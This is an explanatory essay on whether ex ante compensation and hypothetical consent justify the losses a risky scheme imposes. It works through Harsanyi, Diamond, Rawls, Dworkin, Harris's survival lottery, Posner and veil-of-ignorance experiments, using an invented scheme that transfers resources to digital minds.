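# Ex ante compensation and hypothetical consent: can a risky scheme that favours everyone in advance justify the losses that follow?

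## The question and a worked example

Ex ante compensation is a favourable chance or an outright payment that a person receives for bearing a risk, before anyone knows who will lose by it. Hypothetical consent is consent that people never gave but would have given if asked under stated conditions. Both ideas come up when a policy improves everyone's prospects at the time of adoption but later leaves some people much worse off than they would have been without it. If those people ask what justifies their loss, defenders of the policy may answer that the gamble was a good one for everyone, including the losers, and that the losers would have taken it themselves. Whether such answers are good enough is a question in moral philosophy, welfare economics and legal theory, and recently also in writing on artificial intelligence.

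Humans now control the world's land, energy and capital, but digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and may have interests of their own, might one day do far more with the same resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) imagine that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year. They call a being that is so much better than a human at turning resources into well-being a super-beneficiary. Giving resources to such minds need not impoverish humanity, because an economy that includes digital minds might grow so rich that a small fraction of it would be worth more than everything people own today. A scheme for transferring resources could therefore improve every human's prospects, but it could also ruin some humans if they gave up what they lived on and received none of the promised wealth.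 Shulman and Bostrom ask whether measures that are part of a compromise that looks attractive in advance would still be permissible when the time came to carry them out.

No such scheme exists, and digital minds may not exist either. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, published in January 2026, describes them as "for now, largely hypothetical". Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 experts about computer systems capable of subjective experience. The median respondent gave a 90% chance that such systems are possible in principle, a 20% chance that someone will have built one by 2030, and a 50% chance by 2050. Caviola and Saad warn that the sample probably leaned towards people who take the subject seriously. The moral problem does not depend on these forecasts, since new vaccines and new forms of transport already raise it.

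### Judging before and judging after

Judging a policy ex ante means judging it by people's prospects before the risk is resolved, and judging it ex post means judging it by how they fare afterwards. Both are methods for someone who has to choose now without knowing what will happen, although "ex post" sounds like hindsight, as Adler and Sanchirico (2006) point out in *Inequality and Uncertainty*. An official who reasons ex ante treats the policy as giving each person a lottery ticket, works out what each ticket is worth to its holder, and compares the tickets. An official who reasons ex post judges the whole spread of well-being in each possible outcome, then weights those judgments by the outcomes' probabilities. Suppose a policy is certain to hurt one person in a town, but nobody can tell which. Everyone's ticket looks the same, but somebody gets hurt in every outcome, and the official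 who reasons ex post can count that against the policy without knowing who the victim will be.

A person's expected well-being under a policy is the average of the levels of well-being they might end up with, each weighted by its probability. It is measured in units of well-being, not money. Most people would refuse an even bet for half their savings because the loss would hurt more than the win would please, but a well-made scale of well-being already accounts for this. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012), in *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, construct their scale so that an option has higher expected utility for someone exactly when a calm deliberator who had all the pertinent information and considered only that person's self-interest would prefer it. Nobody can then object that a sensibly cautious person would turn down the option with the higher expected value, because any option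 such a person would turn down has a lower expected value on this scale.

According to the ex ante Pareto principle, one should choose an option if it gives every person higher expected well-being than every other option does. (Economists name such principles after Vilfredo Pareto.) Adler and Sanchirico use a slightly wider form, which also covers a set of lotteries that is better for at least one person and worse for none. They state it in terms of well-being rather than preference to avoid assuming that a good life consists in getting what one prefers. A similar principle applies to outcomes. One outcome is better than another if somebody is better off in it and nobody is worse off. Few people dispute this principle, but it is an easy mistake to infer the ex ante principle from it, since a policy can be a good bet for everyone even though no possible outcome benefits everyone.

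### Three justifications that sound alike

A defender who tells the loser "it was in your interest when we chose" makes a claim about the odds and what people knew. The legal philosopher Dworkin, in *The Original Position*, explains the relevant sense of "interest" with a horse race. A bettor has an antecedent interest in backing the horse that offers the best odds, all things considered, even if it loses, and an actual interest in backing the horse that wins, even if that bet looked silly at the time. The loser in a risky scheme is like a bettor whose well-chosen horse lost. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, who go on to dispute this defence, imagine a benefactor who picks a risky medicine for two children and tells each of them that she did "the best I could for you", given what she then knew. Such a claim does not concern anyone's will, so it can be true of an infant, or of someone who would have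 hated the idea.

"You would have agreed" does concern the will, but only indirectly. Actual consent requires an act, such as signing or raising a hand, or a meaningful omission, such as staying silent where silence plainly counts as a choice. A. John Simmons, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consent* (1998), lists the conditions under which such an act binds the person who performs it. The person must know the crucial facts, intend to consent, be competent, and be free from coercion and the like. The content must also be acceptable; most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to become a slave.

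Hypothetical consent is only a claim about what somebody would have done, so there is no act to which such conditions could apply. *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy* (Enoch 2017) begins with a patient who arrives unconscious at an emergency room and needs a blood transfusion. Doctors ordinarily need a patient's permission for that. She cannot give it, but it seems to matter that she would have if she had been awake. Whether someone would have consented depends heavily on the hypothetical situation. Simmons distinguishes between what fully rational people would accept, what the real people would have accepted if pressed for an answer, and what they would have accepted had they been able to answer, which is the patient's case. These distinctions matter for gambles in particular, because a fully rational person might take a bet that the real person, being timid or devout, would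 have declined.

One defence of a risky scheme is that the people who lose were paid for the risk. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, the philosopher Endörfer (2025) compares two ways of compensating people who live under a flight path and never fly. Each has a one-in-a-million chance of severe injury from falling debris, and $500,000 would fully compensate for the injury. Ex post compensation pays people for losses they have actually suffered, so each injured person gets $500,000 and everyone else gets nothing. Ex ante compensation pays everyone for the risk in advance, so each person gets 50 cents ($500,000 multiplied by one in a million) and the injured get nothing more. If ten million people live under the flight path, the expected number of injuries is ten, so either arrangement costs about $5 million. The two are worth the same to a risk-neutral person who has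 not yet been hit, but an injured person gets $499,999.50 less under ex ante compensation.

Ex ante compensation doesn't have to be cash. If a scheme exposes people to a danger but also gives them a good chance of a large benefit, its defenders can describe that chance as compensation for the danger. The people under the flight path get no such chance, so someone would have to pay them separately.

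People often treat these justifications as one because, in the easy cases, all of them hold at once. Rational, self-interested people agree to what is in their antecedent interest, and a bet is in their antecedent interest when the possible gain compensates for the possible loss. Craswell (1992), in *Efficiency and Rational Bargaining in Contractual Settings*, recalls that the judge Richard Posner defended efficient legal rules both because they are efficient and because rational parties would all have consented to them. The philosopher of law Jules Coleman replied that consent, at least on some understandings of it, added nothing to the argument from efficiency.

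In other cases, a scheme may meet one of these conditions but not another. Someone with a religious objection to gambling may refuse an excellent bet even though it is in her interest. A father may accept a terrible bet for his children's sake even though it is not in his own interest. And a company may send a cheque for the going rate to a householder who would have refused to bear the risk at any price. She has been paid, in a sense, but the cheque is not evidence of what she would have accepted.

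### The worked scheme

An invented example will serve for comparing these arguments. Imagine 1,000 humans, each with a well-being of 8. They can keep things as they are, or they can adopt a scheme that moves much of what they own to digital minds and gives each human a 90% chance of rising to 10 and a 10% chance of falling to 2. The numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic and forecast nothing. Each person's expected well-being under the scheme is

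0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 9.0 + 0.2 = 9.2

against 8 without it. Put as gains and losses, each person has a 90% chance of gaining 2, worth 1.8, and a 10% chance of losing 6, worth minus 0.6, for a net expected gain of 1.2. The gamble would stay favourable for any chance of loss below 25%. Since the scheme is better in expectation for all 1,000 people, and the only alternative is to leave things alone, the ex ante Pareto principle tells in its favour. All three justifications look available as well: the scheme was in each person's antecedent interest, a rational and self-interested person would have accepted it, and the 90% chance of a gain can pass for the price of the 10% chance of a loss.

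The scheme includes no ex post compensation. Endörfer takes the standard account of full compensation from Robert Nozick, on which a payment fully compensates someone if it leaves them no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Full compensation here would raise every loser from 2 back to 8. If exactly 100 people lost, this would take 600 units of well-being, and the 900 winners would have gained 1,800 in total. However, well-being does not transfer between people the way money does.

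The example does not yet specify how anyone comes to lose. It has four versions, and the later disputes are about whether those versions differ morally.

In *drawn losers*, chance determines which 100 of the 1,000 people lose after the scheme is adopted, and nobody needs to act further. Each person therefore has a 10% chance of losing. Pedestrian deaths after the arrival of the motor car, one of Adler and Sanchirico's opening examples, are roughly like this.

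In *hidden losers*, an existing fact settles who the 100 will be, but nobody knows who they are. They might share an undetected trait that makes them unsuited to life under the new arrangements, as people with an undetected allergy might die of a new vaccine. On the evidence anyone has, each person again has a 10% probability of being among the 100, but this is a different kind of probability. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* distinguishes epistemic risk, which depends on what people know, from objective risk. The epistemic risk is 10% for everyone, but objectively 100 people were certain to lose from the start and 900 were never in danger.

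In *Shared fate*, everyone's outcome depends on the same event. There is a 90% probability that all 1,000 people rise to 10 and a 10% probability that they all fall to 2. Each person's chance of losing is therefore 10%.

In *staged taking*, a lottery picks 100 people, and officials then take their holdings, leaving each of them at 2. Beforehand, each person has a 100-in-1,000 chance of being picked.

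| Version | What settles who loses | One person's odds at adoption | How many end at 2 | Total well-being afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawn losers | Chance, after adoption | 90% of 10, 10% of 2 | 100, for certain | 9,200 |
| Hidden losers | An existing fact that nobody knows | 90% of 10, 10% of 2 | 100, for certain | 9,200 |
| Shared fate | One event for everybody | 90% of 10, 10% of 2 | None (90%) or all 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 or 2,000; 9,200 expected |
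| Staged taking | A lottery, then the acts of officials | 90% of 10, 10% of 2 | 100, for certain | 9,200 |

On the day of adoption, each person's prospects are worth 9.2 in every row, but the rows differ in how outcomes are distributed across people. With drawn losers, hidden losers and staged taking, it is certain that 100 people will end up far below the other 900, and no outcome leaves everyone above 8. With shared fate, everyone always ends up at the same level, and there is a 90% chance that everyone gains. A loss would fall on everyone at once, however, leaving nobody to compensate the losers. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve expressly exempt cases in which everyone's outcomes are perfectly correlated from their argument against the ex ante Pareto principle.

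Staged taking differs from the other cases in its timing. Dworkin observes that a bet on a horse may be in someone's antecedent interest before the race starts but not, at the same odds, after the horse has stumbled on the first turn. The lottery in staged taking changes people's antecedent interests in the same way. Before the draw, each of the 1,000 people can expect 9.2. After it, the 100 whose names were drawn can expect 2 if the officials go ahead. At that point the officials have not yet taken anything, but they know whose holdings they are about to take.

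## 1953 to 1967: Harsanyi's theorem and Diamond's objection

All four versions of the worked scheme have an expected total well-being of 9,200, compared with 8,000 without the scheme. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for ranking policies by expected total well-being alone. One concerns what a person would choose if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. The other is a theorem about how a society must rank gambles if it respects what its members agree on. If either argument is sound, every version of the scheme is worth adopting, and it makes no moral difference how the losses come about.

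### An equal chance of being anyone

A landlord who opposes a property tax may sincerely think it is bad for society, but his rental income gives him a motive to think so. Harsanyi (1953), in *Cardinal utility in welfare economics and in the theory of risk-taking*, proposed a way to distinguish moral judgments from self-interested ones. The landlord's judgment is impartial if he would still make it without knowing which position in society he held, and with an equal chance of holding each. He has to imagine having other people's tastes as well as their circumstances, so when he imagines being someone who hates singing, he must place no value on having an opera house. Harsanyi later named part of this requirement the acceptance principle. Fleurbaey and Zuber (2020), in *A new puzzle in the social evaluation of risk*, explain that under this principle a chooser who knows for certain which person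 she will become must adopt that person's preferences.

The chooser now faces an ordinary gamble. Utility, in the sense that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the word, is a number for each outcome, scaled so that a rational person prefers whichever gamble has the higher expected number. In a society of n people, the chooser has a probability of 1/n of being each of them, so the expected utility of living in that society is

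(1/n) × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)

where u₁ is the first person's utility, and so on. This is just the average. In a passage that the online essay *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* reproduces, Harsanyi writes that the arithmetical mean "gives the actuarial value of his uncertain prospects". The average depends on who is in the pool of people the chooser might turn out to be, which matters a good deal once later writers add digital minds to it.

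In the worked scheme, 900 people end up at 10 and 100 at 2. The average is 9.2, so the chooser takes the scheme over a certain 8. He would also take it if everyone knew in advance that the 100 oldest people would fall to 2, because he would still have a 10% chance of being one of them and the average would still be 9.2. The ex ante Pareto principle does not recommend the scheme in that case, because the 100 oldest people can expect 2 instead of 8.

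The difference is that nobody bears the equal-chance chooser's risk. The chooser is a device for thinking impartially, whereas ex ante Pareto uses the odds that each person really faces. On Harsanyi's account, "you would have accepted this if you had not known who you were" is true of any policy that raises the average, including one that singles out its victims from the start. "Your own odds were good" is a more demanding claim. The two coincide in the worked scheme because everyone starts at the same level and faces the same odds, so it is easy to treat the first claim as if it justified as much as the second.

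John Rawls made a similar device, the veil of ignorance, famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His choosers also pursue their own interests without knowing their social and economic position, but they follow the maximin rule, which selects the option with the best worst outcome. They would reject the worked scheme because 2 is worse than 8. Harsanyi replied in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?* (1975) that this rule leads to absurd decisions. Applied without restriction, it would forbid a change that raised 999,999 people from 8 to 100 and lowered one person from 8 to 7.9. Rawls meant the rule for choosing the basic principles of a society, not for every gamble, so such examples do not quite refute him, but they do make it hard to believe that an impartial chooser would always be so cautious.

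### The theorem of 1955

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, also gave an argument that needs no imaginary chooser. It has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of gambles follows expected utility.
2. Society's ranking of gambles does too. There is a number W for the social value of each outcome, and society prefers the gamble with the higher expected W.
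3. Society respects unanimity. If one gamble gives everyone higher expected utility than another, society prefers it, and if two gambles give everyone the same expected utility, society is indifferent between them.

It follows that, apart from a constant that affects no comparison,

W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

where the a's are fixed weights. Social value is a weighted sum of individual utilities and can't be anything else.

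Two people are enough to see why. Write (x, y) for an outcome that gives Ann x and Bob y, let W(0, 0) be zero, and assume that the outcomes the argument needs are all possible. Compare two tosses of a fair coin. The first leads to (x, 0) on heads and (0, y) on tails. The second leads to (x, y) on heads and (0, 0) on tails. Ann's expected utility is x/2 in both and Bob's is y/2 in both, so by the third premise society is indifferent between them. By the second premise, society values each toss at the average of its two outcomes. Therefore

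½W(x, 0) + ½W(0, y) = ½W(x, y) + ½W(0, 0)

and, since the last term is zero, W(x, y) = W(x, 0) + W(0, y). Ann's utility and Bob's make separate contributions to social value, which simply add up.

Each person's contribution must also be proportional to their utility. A gamble that yields (x, 0) with probability p, and (0, 0) otherwise, gives Ann an expected utility of px and Bob an expected utility of 0. The certain outcome (px, 0) does the same, so society must again be indifferent, and W(px, 0) = p × W(x, 0). Halving Ann's utility therefore halves her contribution, and the same holds for any other fraction, so W(x, 0) must be a constant times x. The same argument applies to Bob.

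The theorem does not require the weights to be equal. A society that counted Ann ten times as much as Bob would satisfy all three premises. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* notes that one could add an assumption of equality, but that Harsanyi thought this unnecessary because a chooser with an equal chance of being anyone already weights everyone equally. His argument therefore takes the weighted sum from the 1955 theorem and the equal weights from the 1953 model. In a population of fixed size, ranking by the equally weighted sum is the same as ranking by the average.

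The result conflicts with concern for how well-being is distributed. Suppose Ann and Bob can have utilities of (2, 2) for certain or toss a coin between (4, 0) and (0, 4). Each expects 2 either way, so society must be indifferent, even though the toss is certain to leave one of them with everything. With equal weights, (4, 0) and (0, 4) are equally good, so each must be exactly as good as (2, 2). Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, calls this indifference to distribution the most disturbing feature of utilitarianism and notes that many analysts think it fatal. The fact that money matters more to the poor doesn't remove the problem, because these numbers already measure utility.

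Anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off has to drop one of the premises, whatever formula they use. Suppose an official values a person's life at minus one divided by that person's well-being, so that a rise from 2 to 3 counts fifteen times as much as a rise from 9 to 10. Without the scheme, the total value is 1,000 × (−1/8) = −125. With the scheme and losers drawn by lot, it is 900 × (−1/10) + 100 × (−1/2) = −140. The official rejects the scheme, even though it would raise everyone's expected well-being from 8 to 9.2. She still maximises an expected social value but gives up ex ante Pareto, as Fleurbaey does with a different formula.

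A sceptic may answer that the theorem is about utilities, which record how people choose among gambles, and that a taste for gambling should have no bearing on how well off someone is when there is no risk. Fleurbaey and Zuber show that leaving out risk attitudes in this way conflicts with other plausible principles. Suppose Carla, who is cautious, thinks an even chance of £100 or nothing exactly as good as £30 for certain, while Ben, who is bolder, thinks it as good as £50. Suppose also that attitudes to risk make no difference when there is no risk, so that Carla and Ben are equally well off whenever they have the same sum for certain. If both hold the gamble on the same coin toss, they will be equally well off whether it lands heads or tails, so it seems that they must be equally well off now. But if we respect their own preferences, Carla is now as well off as someone with £30, and Ben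 is as well off as someone with £50.

At least one of three claims must be given up: that two people are equally well off if they will be equally well off however the coin lands, that their preferences among gambles should be respected, or that attitudes to risk are irrelevant when there is no risk. Harsanyi gives up the third, which is defensible. The scale of well-being used in the worked scheme does the same, since a person's expected well-being on that scale is supposed to track which gambles are in that person's interest. The sceptic's distinction therefore does not avoid the theorem in the worked scheme.

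### Diamond's coin

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected to the second premise with an example that Fleurbaey presents in a table. Ann and Bob both want an indivisible prize, worth 4 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The choice is between giving it to Ann and tossing a coin for it.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand it to Ann: Ann | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Hand it to Ann: Bob | 0 | 0 | 0 |
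| Toss for it: Ann | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Toss for it: Bob | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The utilities add up to 4 whatever happens, so the two procedures are equally good when judged by an equally weighted sum. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance. Most people would probably agree, especially if they imagine being Bob.

Diamond's preference for the toss conflicts with social expected utility but not with unanimity, since the toss improves Bob's prospects and worsens Ann's. Ann's having the prize and Bob's having it are equally good, say with a social value of 4 each. The expected social value of the toss is then ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. Diamond ranks the toss above both outcomes, but a society that maximises expected value can never rank a mixture of two equally good outcomes above both of them. His alternative, which Fleurbaey labels ex-ante egalitarianism, keeps the Pareto principle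 and applies the concern for equality to people's expected utilities. The toss gives Ann and Bob expected utilities of 2 each, while the gift gives Ann 4 and Bob 0, so the toss is better by that measure.

Diamond's objection gives the losers in the worked scheme no grounds for complaint. The scheme improves everyone's prospects by the same amount, so an ex-ante egalitarian accepts it, as Harsanyi does. The two disagree only when it is known in advance that the victims will be the 100 oldest people. Harsanyi would accept that policy too, but Diamond can object that it leaves some people with prospects of 10 and others with prospects of 2. His example supports the view that really having had a chance matters morally, which favours justifying the scheme by people's actual odds.

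Harsanyi's defenders have a good reply to the example. If it matters that Bob had a fair chance, losing a toss is a different outcome from never being considered, and the table should not put both at 0. Fleurbaey, who attributes this view to the philosopher John Broome, treats having had a chance of winning as a fact about a person's own life that can affect that person's utility. If whichever of Ann and Bob loses a fair toss gets 1, the toss has a total of 5 and the gift a total of 4, so the toss ranks higher and every premise can be kept.

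But if this reply lets us redescribe outcomes whenever the theorem has an unwelcome implication, the theorem rules out much less than it seemed to. It also isn't obvious that losing a fair toss is better for Bob than not getting the prize without one, since he may not care about the toss at all. We can think that a procedure treated him unfairly without thinking that it lowered his well-being, and in that case the extra unit in the table wrongly records the unfairness as a difference in his well-being.

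Diamond's alternative has a more serious defect, which Fleurbaey illustrates with a changing climate. Put invented numbers on his case: the people of the high latitudes and those of the low latitudes are all at 5, and climate change will either raise the first group to 9 and lower the second to 1, or do the reverse, with equal probability. Everyone still expects 5, so an ex-ante egalitarian finds no harm in it. But she is certain that, whichever way it goes, she will judge the result much worse than what people had before. Harsanyi avoids the contradiction, though only because he does not mind the inequality in either case. (Critics have also complained that ex-ante egalitarianism recommends tossing the coin again after Ann has won. Epstein and Segal reply that one may compute the chances at a single relevant time, and the problem returns in disputes about changes of mind after a lottery.)

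### What people choose behind a veil

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about what a self-interested person would choose without knowing his own position, and psychologists have since put such choices to real people. Huang, Greene and Bazerman (2019), in *Veil-Of-Ignorance Reasoning Favors the Greater Good*, report seven experiments with 6,261 participants. In a typical experiment, one group first imagined having an equal chance of being each person in a dilemma, and chose purely out of self-interest. They then gave a moral judgment on the ordinary version of the dilemma, as did a control group that skipped the first step.

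Suttie's *How to trick your mind into making fair decisions* (2019) describes a case in which a hospital could save nine earthquake victims by taking one patient off oxygen. Participants who had imagined a 9-in-10 chance of being a victim chose to save the nine significantly more often than the control group. Another experiment used real money. A $200 donation could cure one person of blindness in the United States or two in India. Marketplace's *Want to be fair?* (2020) reports that participants behind the veil, who heard that they had a one-in-three chance of being the American and a two-in-three chance of being one of the Indians, gave to the Indian charity more often.

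Huang and colleagues tested whether the exercise merely got people to do arithmetic. They asked 735 participants about a self-driving car that could kill either its one passenger or nine pedestrians. One group imagined having an equal chance of being any of the ten people. The control group did a similar exercise with the odds reversed, so that each person imagined a 9-in-10 chance of being the passenger. The first group still gave more utilitarian answers afterwards, which suggests that impartiality, and not just calculation, influenced them.

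Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, seem to have found the opposite. They recruited 2,508 people for five online studies, of whom 2,101 remained after exclusions. Each participant harvested trees for a bonus in a group of four, whose fields ranged from sparse to dense. The other three members were bots, although in most of the studies participants believed they were playing with humans. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping with the harvest. It could collect as many trees as possible, by helping those in the dense fields, or collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew their own field when they chose, and the others learned it only afterwards.

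Behind the veil, most people chose to help the worst off. In the first study, the odds of choosing that principle were 9.3 times as high behind the veil as among those who knew their field, but with only 239 recruits the 95% confidence interval ran from 2.7 to 37.6. Larger studies gave smaller, more precise odds ratios of 2.6 with 890 recruits and 2.2 with 891, the latter in a version where participants steered a figure around the fields in real time. The effect remained when participants knew that they were playing with bots, with an odds ratio of 4.5. It did not appear in the fifth study, which replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B".

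The two sets of results can be reconciled. In the hospital case somebody dies under either option, and in the charity experiment somebody stays blind. Because the worst position is equally bad under both options, maximin ranks them equally, and a follower of Rawls could break the tie by helping the larger number. Harsanyi and Rawls can therefore both accept what Huang and colleagues found. In the harvesting game, the two principles differ in how the worst-off player fares, and most participants sided with Rawls. The worked scheme resembles the game in this respect, since its losers end at 2 when nobody would otherwise be below 8. Evidence that people behind a veil prefer saving nine lives to saving one therefore gives the scheme little support.

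The instructions also differed. Huang and colleagues told people the odds and asked them to consult their own interests, whereas Weidinger and colleagues offered a choice of principles, one of which mentioned "the most disadvantaged". Weidinger's participants do not seem to have treated the choice as a gamble. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5%. The largest harvesting bonus was £1.50, and few people are seriously averse to risk over sums like that. Someone who wanted only the highest expected bonus would have told the assistant to collect as many trees as possible. In *Moral reasoning behind the veil of ignorance*, Bruno et al. (2023) again used dilemmas about self-driving cars, with one veil modelled on Rawls and another on Harsanyi, and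 found that the order in which people received information seemed to matter.

This makes it risky to infer hypothetical consent from such experiments. They cannot show what a fully rational and self-interested person would accept, because many participants were not trying to be self-interested. They offer some evidence about what real people would accept, but the answer changes with the wording and structure of the choice, so "people would have agreed to it behind a veil" means little until someone specifies the veil. They also compare groups, and the person who loses under a real scheme may belong to the minority who would have chosen differently, so the majority's acceptance does not amount to her consent, even hypothetically.

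In one part of the harvesting studies, Weidinger and colleagues came closer to asking the losers. After the round, they gave each participant a new field at random and asked which principle they would choose for another round. Some people who had benefited from their chosen principle would lose by it in their new field. In the second study, among participants who had first chosen behind the veil, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst off kept that principle after moving to a better field. Only 29% of those who had chosen the largest total kept it after moving to a poor field. But only 96 people who had chosen behind the veil faced such a reversal, and the extra round was hypothetical. Someone can also consistently agree to a bet and then decline to make it again once they know they will lose.

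## 1973 to 1990: Survival lotteries, imagined contracts and consent inferred from advantage

The people who lose under a real scheme never chose it from behind a veil of ignorance, and usually nobody asked for their consent. Dworkin argued against Rawls in 1973 that even if we were certain people would have accepted a gamble, that would not entitle anyone to hold them to it.

### Agreements that nobody made

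A real contract is a reason for holding people to its terms even if they were foolish to sign it, but an imagined contract is not. Dworkin calls it "no contract at all". In his example, two people are playing poker when they find, in the middle of a hand, that the pack is a card short. One wants to throw in the hand, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would no doubt have agreed to throw in such hands if somebody had raised the matter before the deal. But telling him this only makes the point that the rule is fair and that nobody without a winning hand would dispute it. If he can show that the rule is unfair, the imagined agreement gives him no separate reason to follow it.

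Sometimes the fact that a player would have agreed to a rule does not even suggest that the rule is fair. He may have wanted to play so badly that he would have accepted any rule the other player insisted on. He can admit this and add that he was lucky nobody insisted. People often accept poor terms because they have no better offer, so we learn little from a forecast that the public would have accepted a risky scheme unless we also know why they would have accepted it.

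Dworkin's other examples depend on timing. Suppose you would have sold me a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you discover that it is valuable. A court could not fairly make you sell it to me for $100 on Wednesday. Similarly, the holder of a ticket on a longshot might gladly sell it before the race for twice what he paid, but nobody may take it from him at that price when the horse is about to win.

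These examples count against staged taking, where officials take something from people after their interests have changed. They count less clearly against drawn losers, where the authorities impose the scheme while each person can still expect 9.2 from it, and nobody has to enforce anything afterwards. It is as if I had taken your painting on Monday, when neither of us knew what it was worth, and left you $100. You could still object that the painting was not mine to take, but not that your interests had changed in the meantime.

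Dworkin accepts that if a principle really were in everyone's antecedent interest, that would count in favour of its fairness. But he objects that Rawls's choosers are ignorant of things that real people know about themselves, so what is in the choosers' interest may not be in ours. One might reply that the veil hides only knowledge that nobody should exploit, but Dworkin answers that it also makes the choosers more cautious than many real people would be. If less cautious principles are plainly unfair, we can rule them out without consulting the choosers. If they are not plainly unfair, the veil leaves out an interest of the talented people who favour them. This objection does not apply to the worked scheme, because its 1,000 members really do not know who will lose.

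Dworkin makes an exception for the unconscious patient who needs blood. Even if the patient later has a religious conversion and condemns the doctor, he was disposed to accept the transfusion at the time, and he lost nothing by not being consulted.

### The survival lottery

*The Survival Lottery* (Harris, 1975) describes a scheme that might improve everyone's prospects but that hardly anyone would want to see implemented. Two patients, Y and Z, are dying. One needs a heart and the other needs lungs. Surgeons have perfected transplants but have no spare organs. Y and Z point out that killing one healthy person would save them both. They accept that doctors can't just seize passers-by, so they propose giving everyone a number. Whenever two or more patients need organs that ordinary deaths have not supplied, a computer will pick a suitable donor at random, and doctors will kill that person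 and use the organs.

In *Utility and the Survival Lottery*, Singer estimates that one donor might save four or five people, so that at first glance it would be imprudent not to join. Suppose that in an invented community of 100,000, 500 people a year die for lack of an organ. If each donor saves five, the doctors kill 100 people and save 500, and each member's annual risk of dying, either for lack of an organ or as a donor, falls from 0.5% to 0.1%. If each donor saves only two, the risk still falls by half.

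This arithmetic assumes that everyone is equally likely to need an organ. Someone whose risk of organ failure was only 0.05% would double her risk of death by joining the lottery, which carries a risk of 0.1%. Harris would exclude patients who brought their illness on themselves, such as a heavy smoker with lung cancer, though he admits that doctors would find it agonisingly hard to identify them. Excluding them would not help people who are at low risk because they are young or come from healthy families. The lottery is a good bet for everyone only if people join before they know their individual risks.

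Harris spends most of the article answering objections. People might live in terror of being called, but he replies that their chance of being called might be smaller than their chance of dying on the roads, which few of them fear. If someone objects that the donor, A, is a unique individual and not a store of spare parts, Y and Z can say the same of themselves. To the objection that doctors should not play God, Harris replies that leaving things alone when we could change them also determines who dies.

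Harris is less convincing about the difference between killing and letting die. He says that appealing to it begs the question, because Y and Z maintain that doctors who refuse to save them are killing them. But Y and Z beg the question just as much if they merely assert this. An opponent might instead object that doctors carrying out the lottery would aim at A's death, whereas nobody aims at the deaths of Y and Z. Y and Z reply that they want only a couple of A's organs and would be delighted if artificial ones would do, but a poisoner who wants only an inheritance could offer much the same defence.

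Another proposal is to exclude healthy people from the lottery. Y's lungs could save Z, or Z's heart could save Y, and as many people would survive as if the doctors had killed A. Y and Z object that this treats the sick as a class whose lives matter less. If told that they are going to die anyway, they reply that under the lottery they are not. Their reply is true once the lottery is in force, but it can't be a reason for introducing it.

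Harris suspects that the most promising objection to the survival lottery is the right of self-defence. On this objection, if I may have A killed to save Y and Z, somebody may have me killed to save P and Q, and I am not prepared to agree to that. Harris finds it paradoxical to invoke self-defence against a scheme that gives each person a better chance of living to old age. The paradox disappears if we consider when the choice is made, as Dworkin does. Joining may be prudent before the draw, but running away is prudent once the computer has picked my number. Harris imagines a planet whose inhabitants might regard a man who ran away as a murderer. They would have some grounds for this if he had joined the scheme himself, but far fewer if somebody had enrolled him without asking.

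Harris concedes that we may have to rely on moral intuition to answer Y and Z, but he insists that people also die if we reject the scheme. His lottery is a case of staged taking, because the draw only selects a person and someone must then kill him. Johann Frick later built a test for staged schemes around that further act.

### The losing lottery ticket

Posner used a lottery to defend the rules by which courts decide who pays for accidents. In 1979 he had proposed that the law should maximise wealth. Hammond (1982), in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, explains that this means adding up each person's gains and losses in dollars, measured by what they are willing to pay. Under such a rule, some people lose and receive no compensation. Posner (1980), in *The Ethical and Political Basis of the Efficiency Norm*, argued that many of them had still consented.

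Posner argues that someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses has consented to the loss, provided there was no fraud or duress. The price reflected the odds, so the chance at the prize compensated her before the draw. He extends this reasoning to entrepreneurs who lose money to better competitors. The returns in their line of business already include a premium for that risk. Since they too were compensated in advance, he concludes that they consented to their losses and have no complaint.

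Accident law shows how far he takes this. Under strict liability, a driver who injures someone pays however careful he was. Under a negligence rule, he pays only if he was careless, so anyone whom a careful driver injures must rely on their own insurance. Suppose, to invent some figures, that strict liability costs each driver $1,000 a year in premiums. Negligence costs $600 for liability insurance and $300 for the driver's own injuries, $900 in all, because there are fewer claims to settle. Every driver saves $100 a year. A driver who then suffers an injury that was nobody's fault gets nothing from the person who hit him, but on Posner's view the lower premiums have already compensated him and he has consented to the rule. (Whether a payment to everyone in advance can replace a payment to the actual victim later became a dispute of its own.)

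The same issue of the *Hofstra Law Review* carried several replies. In one of them, *Why Efficiency?*, Dworkin (1980) repeated his point about imagined contracts. The fact that a rule is in someone's interest may be evidence that she would have consented to it, but counterfactual consent is not consent and does not itself give anyone a reason to enforce the rule against her.

Coleman argued that compensating someone does not show that they consented. A vandal who pays for the window he broke has compensated the owner, but the owner has not agreed to anything. The ticket buyer consented by going into a shop and buying a ticket. The fair price explains why she might want one, but she would owe nothing if a stranger pushed a fairly priced ticket through her door and sent her the bill.

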